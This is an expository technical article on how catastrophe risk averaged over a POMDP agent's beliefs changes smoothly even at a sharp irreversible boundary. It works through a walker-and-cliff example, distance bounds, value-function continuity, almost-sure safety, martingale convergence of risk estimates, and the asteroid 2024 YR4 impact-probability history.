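# Smooth catastrophe risk over beliefs when the hidden state has a sharp boundary

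## Hidden states, beliefs and irreversible boundaries

An agent acts under partial observability when it cannot see the full state of its environment and has to infer it from imperfect evidence, as a robot with a noisy position sensor or an aircraft's collision-avoidance system does. Such an agent can judge the danger of an action only by working out how the action would end in each possible state and averaging the results, weighted by the probability of each state. This average may change gradually as the action changes, even when the environment contains a sharp boundary and crossing it means irreversible disaster. Whether a safety margin can rely on that gradual change is a question for control theory, decision theory, statistics and the economics of unknown thresholds.

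### Acting on a belief

The standard model of the situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Karl Johan Åström described it in 1965, and operations researchers developed it further. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces it with the example of a robot moving through an office building. The robot sometimes overshoots a turn and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. It may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, but unable to tell which floor.

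A POMDP has a set of states, which are the possible true conditions of the environment, and a set of actions. A transition rule gives the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a turns state s into state s′. The agent never sees the state, only an observation such as a sensor reading. An observation rule O gives the probability of each observation in each state. A reward function scores the results. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

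Since the state is hidden, the agent works with a belief: a probability distribution b over the states, given everything it has done and observed so far. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a properly computed belief is a complete summary. Further detail about the past would add nothing to what the agent can know about the present state, so it can choose its actions from the belief alone. After each action and observation o, it revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

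b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The sum applies the transition rule to the old belief. The factor O then gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely and less to the others, and the agent rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994), in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, give an example small enough to work by hand. A tiger waits behind one of two doors and a large reward behind the other. The agent may open a door or, for a small fee, listen, and listening points to the correct side with probability 0.85. At the start the agent gives "tiger on the left" a probability of 0.5. It listens and hears the tiger on the left. That sound has a probability of 0.85 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15 if it is on the right, so the new belief is

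(0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

Hearing the tiger on the left again raises the belief to about 0.97, whereas hearing it on the right would have returned the belief to 0.5. Under the best policy that Cassandra and colleagues computed, the agent listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then opens the door on the other side, even though it still believes there is a 3% chance that the tiger is there.

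Scoring actions this way seems to reward the agent merely for believing that it is in a good state, as Kaelbling and colleagues note. They answer that an agent with correct transition and observation rules cannot inflate its reward through false beliefs, because its belief matches the true probabilities of the states. This answer holds only as far as the rules are correct, and the same is true of any probability of catastrophe that an agent computes from its belief.

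### Errors that cannot be undone

In the tiger problem, opening the wrong door incurs a penalty, after which the tiger moves at random and the agent plays again. Over many rounds, a 3% rate of bad openings is a loss to be weighed against other losses. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all learning theory likewise assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that the agent can recover from any error. Some theorists assume periodic resets. Others judge the agent only on how well it does from the state its errors have left it in, so an agent that has already caused an irreversible catastrophe can still count as successful.

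A cliff edge breaks the assumption. An absorbing set is a set of states that the system cannot leave once it has entered, and it is an absorbing unsafe set when those states are also the ones to avoid. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, apply the idea to simulated robots. They call a state irrecoverable when no permitted sequence of actions leads from it back to the conditions in which the task begins. If the probability of entering such a state at step t is εₜ, the probability of still being outside after t steps is the product

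(1 − ε₀)(1 − ε₁) ⋯ (1 − εₜ₋₁).

With a constant risk of 1% per step, the agent has a 37% chance of lasting 100 steps and less than a 1% chance of lasting 500. If the risk per step stays above some fixed positive level, the chance of survival goes to zero over time. The agent can have a nonzero chance of surviving indefinitely only if the risk per step falls fast enough for the sum of all the risks to stay finite.

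In one of Shaik and Venkataraman's tasks, a robot arm moves objects about on a table. They trained the controller by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward, with nobody to put fallen objects back. As they moved the targets closer to the table's edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object permanently out of reach rose from 0.10 to 0.95. For controllers that got a fresh start after every episode, the share stayed at zero. When they added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach, objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended permanently stuck. The shelf is the most informative part of the experiment because it changes only whether the mistake is final, not the task or how often the mistake happens.

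In another of their tasks, the hazard is a region whose inward pull is stronger than the agent's own thrust. One method, which plans with a learned model of its surroundings, eventually found a fast path straight across the region without being captured, but its exploratory runs had ended in the trap. The region was therefore dangerous only while the agent was still learning how to cross it, and an agent with a single life might never have found the path.

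Plaut and colleagues reduce the difficulty to a problem with two actions, which they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell them apart in advance. It can find out only by taking one, which it can't undo, so no learning rule can guarantee a good result. The agent needs something besides trial and error, such as prior knowledge of which actions are dangerous or, as they propose, a mentor it can ask. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, gives the agent an option to abstain for a safe reward of zero, and argues that an agent short of evidence should prefer inaction to a risky action. Learning theorists usually advise optimism about untried actions instead, but that makes sense only where later gains can make up for early mistakes.

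### A cliff at an unknown position

A one-dimensional example covers most of what matters here. A walker in fog chooses a distance a to walk toward a cliff at an unknown position θ. If a exceeds θ, the walker falls and cannot recover; otherwise, nothing bad happens.

The hidden state is θ. The state risk is the probability of catastrophe from an action, given the true state, and at this cliff it takes only two values: 1 if a > θ, and 0 otherwise. Plotted against a, it is flat, jumps once at θ, and is flat again. The walker cannot evaluate it without knowing θ. What the walker can compute is the belief risk, which is the state risk averaged over the belief:

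F(a) = P(θ < a).

*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) uses the same construction for POMDPs in general, with aircraft collision avoidance as one of its test problems. It defines a failure set of state-action pairs, scores each pair 1 if it is in the set and 0 otherwise, and integrates the score over the belief to get the probability that an action fails immediately. The planner works under a chance constraint, which forbids plans whose probability of failure exceeds a stated limit. *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* (Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) counts a system as safe when the belief assigns at most a fixed probability to the unsafe states. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) also uses a sharp boundary, since the set to avoid is the region where some function of the true state is negative, and its guarantee is a probability over the length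 of a mission. All of these methods keep the boundary sharp and apply the safety rule to an average, which need not change as abruptly as the quantity being averaged.

Suppose the cliff is equally likely to be at 8, 10 or 12. Then F is 0 below 8, one third between 8 and 10, two thirds between 10 and 12, and 1 above 12, so it rises in three smaller steps instead of one large jump. With a hundred equally likely positions, it would rise in a hundred steps of one percentage point each. If the probability is spread continuously, so that no single position has a positive probability, the steps disappear.

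Now suppose the walker's belief is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. Then F(a) = Φ((a − 10)/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Action a | State risk if θ = 8 | State risk if θ = 10 | State risk if θ = 12 | Belief risk F(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.7% |
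| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 30.9% |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 69.1% |
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 93.3% |

Belief risk climbs fastest at a = 10, where one more unit of distance adds only about 20 percentage points. The belief risk of 31% at a = 9 is the total probability of the worlds that are certainly fatal at that distance, and the remaining worlds are harmless there. The gradual rise therefore comes entirely from the belief. Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, write the same average for an arbitrary cost and derive a continuous result from a continuous cost, but a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 can't be the source of the continuity.

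### Ignorance and chance

Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge, and aleatory (or aleatoric) when it comes from randomness in the outcome itself. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two examples. Someone who knows no Swahili may give even odds on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, and a fair coin in the air also deserves even odds on head or tail. They can look the word up in a dictionary, but studying the coin won't tell them how the next toss will land.

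The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is clear only within a given model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that uncertainty about a coin toss becomes epistemic for anyone who could measure the coin's full physical state. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) further objects that researchers use the two words for too many different concepts. For the walker in the fog, the model is fixed, and all of the uncertainty is epistemic because a walker who knew θ would be certain of the result of every action.

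Chance can produce a gradual risk curve too. Structural engineers count a structure as failed when the load on it exceeds its resistance, which is a sharp boundary. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, take a normally distributed resistance with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and a load with mean 20 and standard deviation 4. The failure probability is 0.27%, and it varies smoothly with the mean load, through the same function Φ. More data does not reduce the spread where it reflects real variation between storms. Li and colleagues add that engineers almost never know those means and standard deviations exactly. This uncertainty about the parameters adds to the randomness, and they warn against blending the two.

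Different kinds of uncertainty can produce the same risk curve. Suppose a second walker, in clear weather, knows that the cliff is at 10, but gusts of wind shift the walker's intended stopping point by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 2. The chance of going over is Φ((a − 10)/2), the same function as for the walker in the fog. At a = 6, both face a risk of 2.3%. If each walks to 6 a hundred times, the walker in the wind has a 90% chance of going over at some point, because every trip brings a new gust. The total risk for the walker in the fog is still 2.3%, because the cliff does not move and a walker who returns safely from 6 once will do so every time.

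Suppose the walker in the fog adopts a risk limit, δ, of 1%, so that no single decision may carry a higher belief risk. F reaches 1% at a = 5.35, so the walker stops there, 4.65 units short of the cliff's estimated position. This gap is the distance margin. F rises gradually here, so going 0.1 units too far adds only a little more than 0.1 percentage points of belief risk. Both the margin and the gradual slope depend on how little the walker knows about θ, so a good map would change them.

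## Which quantities are smooth, and in what

Belief risk depends on an action and a belief, and the belief changes with each observation. The claim that risk varies smoothly can therefore mean four things, depending on whether the belief, the action, the true state or time changes. For the walker in the fog, risk is smooth in the belief and the action but not in the true state or over time.

### Belief, action, state and time

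Write r(s, a) for the state risk of action a in state s, and R(b, a) for its belief risk under belief b. Then

R(b, a) = Σₛ r(s, a) b(s),

with an integral in place of the sum if the states form a continuum. For a fixed action, this is linear in the belief. If the walker has two maps and thinks each equally likely to be right, the belief risk is halfway between the risks under the two maps.

Linearity limits how much the risk can change when the belief does. The total variation distance between two beliefs is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any single event. Falling on a walk of length a is one such event, so two beliefs cannot disagree about its probability by more than their total variation distance. The bound also holds when the state risk lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and it requires no smoothness at all in the environment. Take two normal beliefs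 with standard deviation 2, one with mean 10 and the other with mean 10.5. Their total variation distance is 0.10, and at a = 10.25 their belief risks do differ by 10 percentage points. At a = 5.35, where the walker with a 1% risk limit stops, they differ by only half a point, although that is half of the limit. (Control theorists often use a doubled version of this distance, which runs from 0 to 2, as Saldi, Yüksel and Linder (2017), in *Finite Model Approximations for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes with Discounted Cost*, do.)

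For a fixed belief, walking a little beyond a increases F by the probability that the cliff lies in the extra stretch, so the slope of F at a is the belief's probability density there. The largest density is a Lipschitz constant for F, an upper bound on how fast F changes per unit of distance. For the walker this constant is 0.20, though the slope at a = 5.35 is only 0.013. A belief over finitely many cliff positions, such as 8, 10 and 12, has no density, and its F rises in steps, so F has no Lipschitz constant. Smoothness in the action therefore depends on the belief, and evidence that concentrates the belief makes F steeper.

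Averaging does not smooth the state risk itself. Suppose two walkers share the belief with mean 10 and both walk to a = 9, but the cliff is at 8.99 for the first and 9.01 for the second. Both compute a risk of 31%, but only the second survives.

The risk can jump over time because a single observation can change the belief abruptly. Suppose the belief risk of a planned walk is 1%, and the walker has a warning device that sounds with probability 0.99 if the walk would be fatal and 0.01 if it would not. By Bayes' rule, the risk rises to 50% if the device sounds and falls to about 0.01% if it stays silent.

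The device has a 2% chance of sounding, and the probability-weighted average of the two possible new risks is again 1%. In general, if the plan and the hidden state stay the same and the agent's model is correct, the expected value of the next belief risk equals the present one. A risk of 1% therefore has at most a 2% chance of ever reaching 50%, however many observations arrive, since otherwise the average over all possible futures would exceed 1%. So large jumps must be rare, but nothing limits their size, and some safety guarantees for robots depend on the assumption that no measurement causes an unsafe jump.

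### How far apart two beliefs are

Total variation does not depend on the distance between states. Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*, point out that two beliefs, each certain of a different state, are as far apart as possible in total variation, however close the two states are. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one belief into the other, so for two such beliefs it equals the distance between the two states.

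The Wasserstein distance is more practical for computation, which often requires replacing a continuous belief with one on a finite grid of points. Saldi and colleagues note that such grid beliefs never converge in total variation to a belief with a density, however fine the grid. If every point is within 1/n of the grid, some grid belief is within 1/n of the original in Wasserstein distance, so the approximation converges as the grid gets finer.

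At a cliff, though, a small Wasserstein distance between two beliefs does not by itself guarantee that they give similar risks. Suppose the walker plans to walk to a = 10. One belief has almost all its probability on the cliff being at 9.99, and the other has almost all of it on 10.01. The Wasserstein distance between them is 0.02, but the risk of the walk is nearly 1 under the first belief and nearly 0 under the second.

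A bound returns if one of the two beliefs has a bounded density. It applies to the Kolmogorov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution functions. For the walker, that gap is exactly the largest difference in belief risk over all possible actions. Let W be the Wasserstein distance and M the highest density that one of the beliefs reaches. In one dimension, a theorem of Pagès and Panloup (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and discrepancies versus Wasserstein distances*, then gives

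largest difference in belief risk ≤ √(2MW).

The other belief can have any shape. *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) has an earlier result of this kind for bounded densities. In *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics*, Gaunt and Li (2022) explain that such a result is useful because a bound on a distribution's Wasserstein distance from a normal one immediately gives a Kolmogorov bound as well.

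The proof replaces the cliff with a ramp of width ε, on which the state risk falls linearly from 1 to 0. The ramp's slope is 1/ε, so its average differs between the two beliefs by at most W/ε. Putting the cliff back adds an error of at most Mε/2, because the belief with the density has density at most M and the area between the ramp and the cliff is ε/2. The sum W/ε + Mε/2 is smallest at ε = √(2W/M), where it equals √(2MW). A ramp on the other side of the cliff gives the same bound in the opposite direction.

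Four pairs of beliefs about the cliff's position show how differently the distances behave.

| First belief | Second belief | Wasserstein distance | Total variation distance | Largest difference in belief risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 10, s.d. 2 | Normal, mean 10.1, s.d. 2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 2 points |
| Normal, mean 10, s.d. 2 | The same, with all probability between 9.5 and 10.5 moved to 9.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 20 points |
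| Uniform from 6 to 14 | 100 evenly spaced, equally likely points in that range | 0.02 | 1 | 0.5 points |
| Normal, mean 9.99, s.d. 0.002 | Normal, mean 10.01, s.d. 0.002 | 0.02 | almost 1 | almost 100 points |

The grid is as far from the uniform belief in Wasserstein distance as the two near-certain beliefs are from each other, and the total variation distances are practically the same too. Yet the risk under the grid is off by at most half a point, while the near-certain beliefs disagree completely about the risk. The difference comes from the density. The uniform belief has a density of 0.125, so the bound allows a gap of 7 points. The near-certain beliefs have a peak density of about 200, so the bound is 280 points, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 100. In the example where the probability slides back to 9.5, the gap is within a fraction of a point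 of the bound, so nobody can tighten the bound much without assuming more about the beliefs.

Pagès and Panloup also give an example in which neither belief has a density. One belief puts all its probability at ½, and the other splits its probability equally between ½ and a point slightly beyond it. As the second point approaches ½, the Wasserstein distance between the beliefs goes to zero, but the Kolmogorov distance stays at ½.

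### From one step to many

A plan is a rule that chooses each action from the observations so far. For any fixed plan, the probability of catastrophe over the whole run is again an average over the starting states, weighted by the starting belief, so the same total variation bound applies. If two starting beliefs are 0.02 apart, the probabilities that a given plan ends in catastrophe differ by at most two percentage points, whether it runs for ten steps or ten thousand. The same bound applies to the lowest probability of catastrophe that any plan can achieve.

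Varying the action is harder over many steps, because an action can affect what the agent will see and therefore believe. Control theorists handle this by treating the belief as the state of a new decision process, the belief-MDP. Given a belief and an action, the next belief is random because it depends on an observation the agent has not yet made. The belief-MDP is weak Feller if the average of every bounded continuous function of the next belief varies continuously with the present belief and action. Continuity in beliefs is defined by weak convergence, under which a belief that puts all its probability on position 0.01 is close to one that puts it all on position 0.

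Kara and Yüksel list two sets of conditions, either of which is enough:

- The transition probabilities are weakly continuous in the state and action, and the observation probabilities are continuous in total variation.
- The transition probabilities are continuous in total variation, and the observation probabilities do not depend on the action.

The first set of conditions allows motion with no randomness, as long as a small change of state or action shifts the next state only slightly. The sensor must meet a stricter requirement, that the probabilities of all possible sets of readings change gradually together. A continuous signal plus noise with a continuous density meets it. The second set requires randomness in the motion but allows a noiseless sensor, provided that the action does not influence the sensor. Kara, Bayraktar and Yüksel (2025), in *Near Optimal Approximations and Finite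 Memory Policies for POMPDs with Continuous Spaces*, give examples of motion that fit each set. Transitions are weakly continuous if the next state is a continuous function of the present state, the action and some noise. They are also continuous in total variation if the noise is additive and has a continuous density.

*Partially Observable Total-Cost Markov Decision Processes with Weakly Continuous Transition Probabilities* (2014) contains the theorem behind the first set of conditions and a counterexample by Huizhen Janey Yu. The counterexample has two equally likely hidden states, and the state never changes. The agent chooses the size a of a probe, between 0 and 1. In state 1 the reading is always 0, and in state 2 it is drawn uniformly from between 0 and a. Any positive probe identifies the state, because the reading in state 2 has no chance of being exactly 0. A probe of size zero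 gives no information. As a shrinks, the readings in state 2 approach 0, so the observations are weakly continuous. But for every positive a, their distribution is at the maximum total variation distance from a reading of exactly 0, so the first set of conditions fails. The second set fails because the action influences the reading.

Suppose that the agent must next take one of two paths and that the hidden state determines which of them is fatal. After any positive probe the agent can avoid catastrophe entirely, but after a zero probe its risk is 50%. If probing also carries a penalty proportional to the probe's size, no best action exists, because halving any positive probe reduces the penalty without adding risk, while reducing it to zero raises the risk to 50%. Theorists look for continuity conditions partly to rule out such cases.

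Weak Feller continuity can hold even when the belief after a particular reading is discontinuous in the action, as in another example from the 2014 paper. The agent again starts with even odds between two states. One reading lowers the probability of state 1 to about 1% if a = 0.01 but raises it to about 99% if a = −0.01. The reading has only a 0.5% chance of occurring at either setting, and this chance goes to zero as a approaches 0, so averages over all readings stay continuous.

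The weak Feller property also doesn't smooth the risk at a known cliff. Saldi and colleagues describe an object that starts at position 0 and moves by exactly the chosen amount a. The next belief puts all its probability on a, and as a goes to 0 it converges weakly to a point mass at 0. If the ground ended immediately beyond 0, the belief risk would be 1 for every positive a and 0 for a = 0. This jump is compatible with the belief-MDP being weak Feller, because the probability of being past an edge is not a continuous function of the belief under weak convergence. Uncertainty about the position removes the problem when the limiting belief has a continuous cumulative distribution function. Pagès and Panloup note that weak convergence is then equivalent to convergence in Kolmogorov distance, so in one dimension the risk converges along with the beliefs.

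### The value of the best plan

A value function gives the best expected total reward obtainable from each belief. A discount factor γ below 1 usually keeps the total finite, by counting a reward k steps ahead at γᵏ of its size. Molloy (2026), in *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions*, proved that this function is Lipschitz in the belief for every discount factor below 1. The theorem assumes finitely many states, actions and measurements, and a reward that is itself Lipschitz in the belief. It covers rewards that depend on the belief directly, such as a bonus for being less uncertain, for which earlier results gave a finite constant only when γ was below 0.5. For an ordinary POMDP with rewards between 0 and Rmax, it recovers the familiar bound

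|V(b) − V(b′)| ≤ Rmax/(1 − γ) · Σₛ |b(s) − b′(s)|.

The sum is twice the total variation distance, and Rmax/(1 − γ) is the largest possible total reward. Two beliefs 0.01 apart in total variation can therefore differ in value by at most 2% of that maximum. With one point for every safe step and γ = 0.99, the maximum is 100 points and the difference is at most 2.

The value is well behaved even though a single observation can move the belief from one extreme to the other. Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the observation, so a rare observation can change the belief a great deal. But the expected future value weights each outcome by that same probability. Molloy's proof extends the value function to beliefs that don't add up to 1, so that the multiplication and the division cancel and what remains is linear in the old belief. A jump in the belief therefore contributes to the expected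 value only in proportion to its probability.

Nothing in this theorem requires neighbouring states to have similar rewards, so it permits a cliff. In exchange, it measures the change in belief by total variation. Results in Wasserstein distance make the opposite trade. Saldi and colleagues wrote in 2017 that Lipschitz conditions on belief transitions were in general prohibitive, but later work found settings in which they hold, and Demirci and colleagues build on it. They state a Lipschitz constant for the value function of

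K₁/(1 − γK₂),

provided that γK₂ is below 1. K₂ bounds how strongly a change in the present belief affects the distribution of the next one. K₁ bounds how fast the cost changes with the hidden state, and a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at a cliff has no finite K₁. An engineer could replace the cliff with a ramp 0.01 units wide, but K₁ would then be 100, and it would grow without limit as the ramp approached the real edge.

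One formula for K₂ applies when the transition probabilities change gradually, in total variation, with the state. It includes a term for how much the sensor's readings overlap between states, and it makes K₂ three times as large for a sensor that separates the states perfectly as for one that gives no information. The guarantee is therefore weaker for the better sensor, but the true sensitivity need not be higher, because K₂ is only an upper bound.

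Without a Lipschitz constant, weak Feller continuity can still justify a numerical approximation. Demirci, Pradhan and Yüksel (2026), in *Near Optimal Finite Model POMDP Approximation of Controlled Diffusion with Partial Information*, prove this continuity for a randomly drifting system that an agent observes through a noisy sensor at regular intervals. They use it to show that a policy computed on a sufficiently fine finite model is nearly optimal for the original system. Their result assumes continuous costs, so it does not extend directly to a cost that jumps at a cliff.

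### Safe with probability one

A stricter safety rule would permit only plans whose probability of catastrophe is exactly zero. This is almost-sure safety, because probability theorists call an event with probability one almost sure. The rule behaves quite differently from one that sets a small positive risk limit.

The difference follows from the formula for belief risk. Belief risk is an average of numbers that are never negative, so it is zero only if every number with positive weight is zero. A plan is therefore almost surely safe exactly when it is safe from every state that has positive probability, however small. (With a continuum of states, what matters is which sets of states have positive probability.) Suppose a walker is certain that the cliff is at 12 and plans to walk to 10. The plan is almost surely safe. If the walker now gives a probability of one in a billion to a cliff at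 8, the total variation distance between the old and new beliefs is one in a billion, and so is the new risk, but the plan is no longer almost surely safe. Two beliefs that give positive probability to the same states agree about almost-sure safety, even if they are nearly as far apart as possible in total variation distance.

For the walker with the normal belief, no walk is almost surely safe. A normal distribution gives some probability to every interval, so even a = 0 has a belief risk of about 3 in 10 million, from cliffs that would already be behind the walker. If the belief were instead uniform between 6 and 14, every walk of up to 6 units would be almost surely safe. Whether a walk is almost surely safe therefore depends on where the tail of the belief ends, which is usually chosen for convenience and which data near the centre can do little to check.

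More evidence often doesn't help either. Bayes' rule eliminates a state only after an observation that could not have occurred in that state. In the tiger problem, listening sometimes points to the wrong side, so either sound is possible whichever door hides the tiger. After ten more sounds from the left than from the right, the probability that the tiger is on the right is about 3 in 100 million. An agent that insisted on almost-sure safety would still refuse to open the right-hand door and would keep listening forever.

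The strict rule has advantages when the modeller can justify hard limits on what is possible. An agent with n hidden states has infinitely many beliefs, but only 2ⁿ − 1 sets of possible states, or 1,023 when n is 10. The next set depends only on the present set, the action and the observation, so for a small model a computer can check almost-sure safety by a finite search. The result also holds when the probabilities are wrong, as long as the model is right about which transitions and observations are possible. If the model omits even one possibility, a plan certified as perfectly safe can be fatal. Under a positive risk limit, by contrast, adding a one-in-a-billion possibility changes the belief risk by at most one in a billion, which affects the decision only for plans that were already at the limit.

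## How evidence sharpens the risk curve

The walker in the fog can learn about the cliff before setting out, for instance by taking readings with a rangefinder. Each reading changes the belief about θ, and therefore the whole curve of belief risk against distance. As readings accumulate, the curve usually gets steeper near the cliff, while the risk of any one walk fixed in advance moves toward 0 or 1. (A walker who picks a new distance after each reading faces a different problem.)

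### The steepest slope

For a normal belief with mean m and standard deviation s, the belief risk is F(a) = Φ((a − m)/s). Its slope is

F′(a) = (1/s) · φ((a − m)/s),

where φ is the standard normal density. This density is largest at zero, where it equals 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The risk curve is therefore steepest at a = m, and its slope there is

1/(s√(2π)) ≈ 0.4/s.

Halving s doubles this slope.

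Suppose each reading equals θ plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Statisticians call the reciprocal of the variance the precision, and in this model, as Cook (2026) explains in *Posterior variance*, every new data point raises it. The precisions simply add up. If the belief starts with standard deviation s₀, then after n readings

1/sₙ² = 1/s₀² + n/σ².

With s₀ = 2 and σ = 2, this gives sₙ = 2/√(n + 1). After 99 readings, the precision rises from 0.25 to 25, s falls from 2 to 0.2, and the steepest slope rises from about 0.20 to 2.0 per unit of distance. Near the middle of the curve, a step of 0.1 units then adds 20 percentage points of risk instead of 2. Since the slope grows with the square root of the number of readings, doubling it from there would take about 300 more readings.

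The curve can't get steeper everywhere, because it still rises only from 0 to 1. The range over which F climbs from 1% to 99% shrinks from 9.3 units to 0.93, and outside that range the curve is flatter than before.

### The expected risk does not change

Now fix a walk and follow its belief risk as readings come in. In the earlier example, using the warning device left the expected risk at 1%. The general proof takes one line. Let bₒ be the belief after observation o, and weight each possible new risk by the probability P(o) of the observation that leads to it:

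Σₒ P(o) R(bₒ, a) = Σₛ r(s, a) b(s) Σₒ P(o | s) = R(b, a).

Weighting each updated risk by P(o) cancels the division by P(o) in Bayes' rule. For any given state s, the probabilities P(o | s) sum to 1 over all observations, so the weighted average equals the original risk. Belief risk is therefore a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value.

The expectation here is the agent's own, taken over everything it thinks possible. Someone who already knew whether the walk was fatal would expect the agent's risk estimate to drift toward the truth. After the agent uses the warning device, its expected estimate is 49.5% if the walk is fatal and 0.51% if it is safe. The agent doesn't know which case applies, so it weights them by 1% and 99%, which gives 1% again.

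The risk of a walk is a martingale that stays between 0 and 1, so with probability one it converges to the probability of catastrophe given all the evidence that will ever arrive. If the risk instead kept swinging from below 20% to above 80% and back, a gambler could repeatedly buy a ticket that pays 1 if the walk is fatal when its fair price was below 0.20, and sell it when the price rose above 0.80. This would earn an unlimited expected profit from fair bets, which is impossible.

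If that evidence eventually reveals whether θ is below a, the limit can only be 0 or 1. This is Lévy's zero-one law, a special case of Lévy's Upward Theorem. Under that theorem, an agent's estimate of a quantity converges with probability one to the true value as its information becomes complete. *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2024) describes the theorem as a foundation of Bayesian epistemology.

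Before any readings, the walk to 5.35 has a belief risk of 1%. Full information changes that risk to 0% in 99% of cases and to 100% in the other 1%, so the average is still 1%. The table shows how the risk moves toward these two values with readings that have an error of 2.

| Readings | s | Steepest slope | Chance that the risk of the walk is now above 1% | Chance that it is now above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
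| 1 | 1.41 | 0.28 | 17% | almost 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.40 | 9% | almost 0 |
| 24 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| 99 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| No limit | toward 0 | grows without bound | 1% | 1% |

A single reading usually lowers the risk a great deal (the median risk afterward is 0.05%), but in about one case in six the risk rises. After 99 readings, only about 1.3% of cases still have a risk between 1% and 99%.

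### An asteroid on a fixed course

Asteroid 2024 YR4, a rock about 60 metres across discovered in December 2024, is a real example of evidence changing a risk estimate. Astronomers could not change its course, so their estimate changed only as they learned more. The probability that it would hit Earth in December 2032 peaked at 2.8% on 18 February 2025 (European Space Agency, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*, 2025). New observations halved it the next day, and a week after the peak it was 0.001%.

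A collision with the Moon remained possible. In May 2025, further measurements by the James Webb Space Telescope reduced the uncertainty about the orbit by 20% but raised the probability of a lunar impact from 3.8% to 4.3% (*The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta*, 2025). De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues used the telescope again in February 2026. Their paper, *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026), gives the asteroid's predicted position as a single coordinate, which changed from −269,000 km, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km, to −280,610 km, with a standard deviation of 720 km. The asteroid would hit the Moon only if the coordinate were between −260,500 and −257,870 km.

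If the prediction is treated as a normally distributed belief, the chance of impact was 4.2% before the new data. Afterwards, the nearest edge of the impact range was 28 standard deviations from the mean, and the chance was practically zero. The steepest slope of the cumulative probability rose 32-fold, from 0.17 to 5.5 percentage points per 100 km. The asteroid was only half a standard deviation from where the astronomers had expected it, so the observation itself was not surprising.

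The temporary rises occurred because the region of possible positions was shrinking and Earth filled a larger fraction of it, as ESA (2025) explained during the scare. For a narrow target at distance d from the centre of a normal belief, the probability of a hit is highest when the standard deviation s equals d. The Moon was about 9,800 km from the centre and s was 23,000 km. If later data had narrowed the belief without moving its centre, the probability of impact would have climbed to about 6.5% before falling.

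Paul Chodas, who directs NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies, had predicted this pattern for Earth, saying that the probability would probably go up and then at some point fall rapidly to zero (Michigan Public, 2025). This is consistent with the martingale property, because a rise can be likely even when the expected change is zero. A risk of 2% could have a 90% chance of rising to 2.2% and a 10% chance of falling to 0.2%, and the average would still be 2%. Chodas added that the probability would have kept rising for a true impactor, but only someone who already knew the asteroid would hit could have counted on that rise.

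### Evidence that never settles the question

Convergence to 0 or 1 requires evidence that distinguishes the possible states. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) separates the two parts of the argument. The martingale property alone makes the estimates converge, and a further condition makes them converge to the truth. For repeated independent observations, that condition is usually identifiability, which means that different states give the observations different probabilities. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under this condition, the belief concentrates in ever smaller neighbourhoods of the true state. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) contains a recent version of this result for a fixed hidden state.

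At the opposite extreme, the observations carry no information about θ. Each reading then has the same probability wherever the cliff is, so Bayes' rule multiplies all the belief's probabilities by the same factor, and rescaling them leaves the belief unchanged. After a million such readings, the steepest slope is still 0.20 and the walk to 5.35 still has a 1% risk. Learning only from having survived earlier walks is a separate case, because that evidence is one-sided.

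With partial information, the risk curve sharpens only up to a limit. Suppose the rangefinder has a constant but unknown offset, and the walker's belief about it is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Unlimited readings reveal the sum of θ and the offset, but not either value separately. The standard deviation of the walker's belief about θ therefore levels off at 0.89, and the curve's steepest slope levels off at 0.45. The remaining uncertainty is still epistemic, because a different instrument could remove it.

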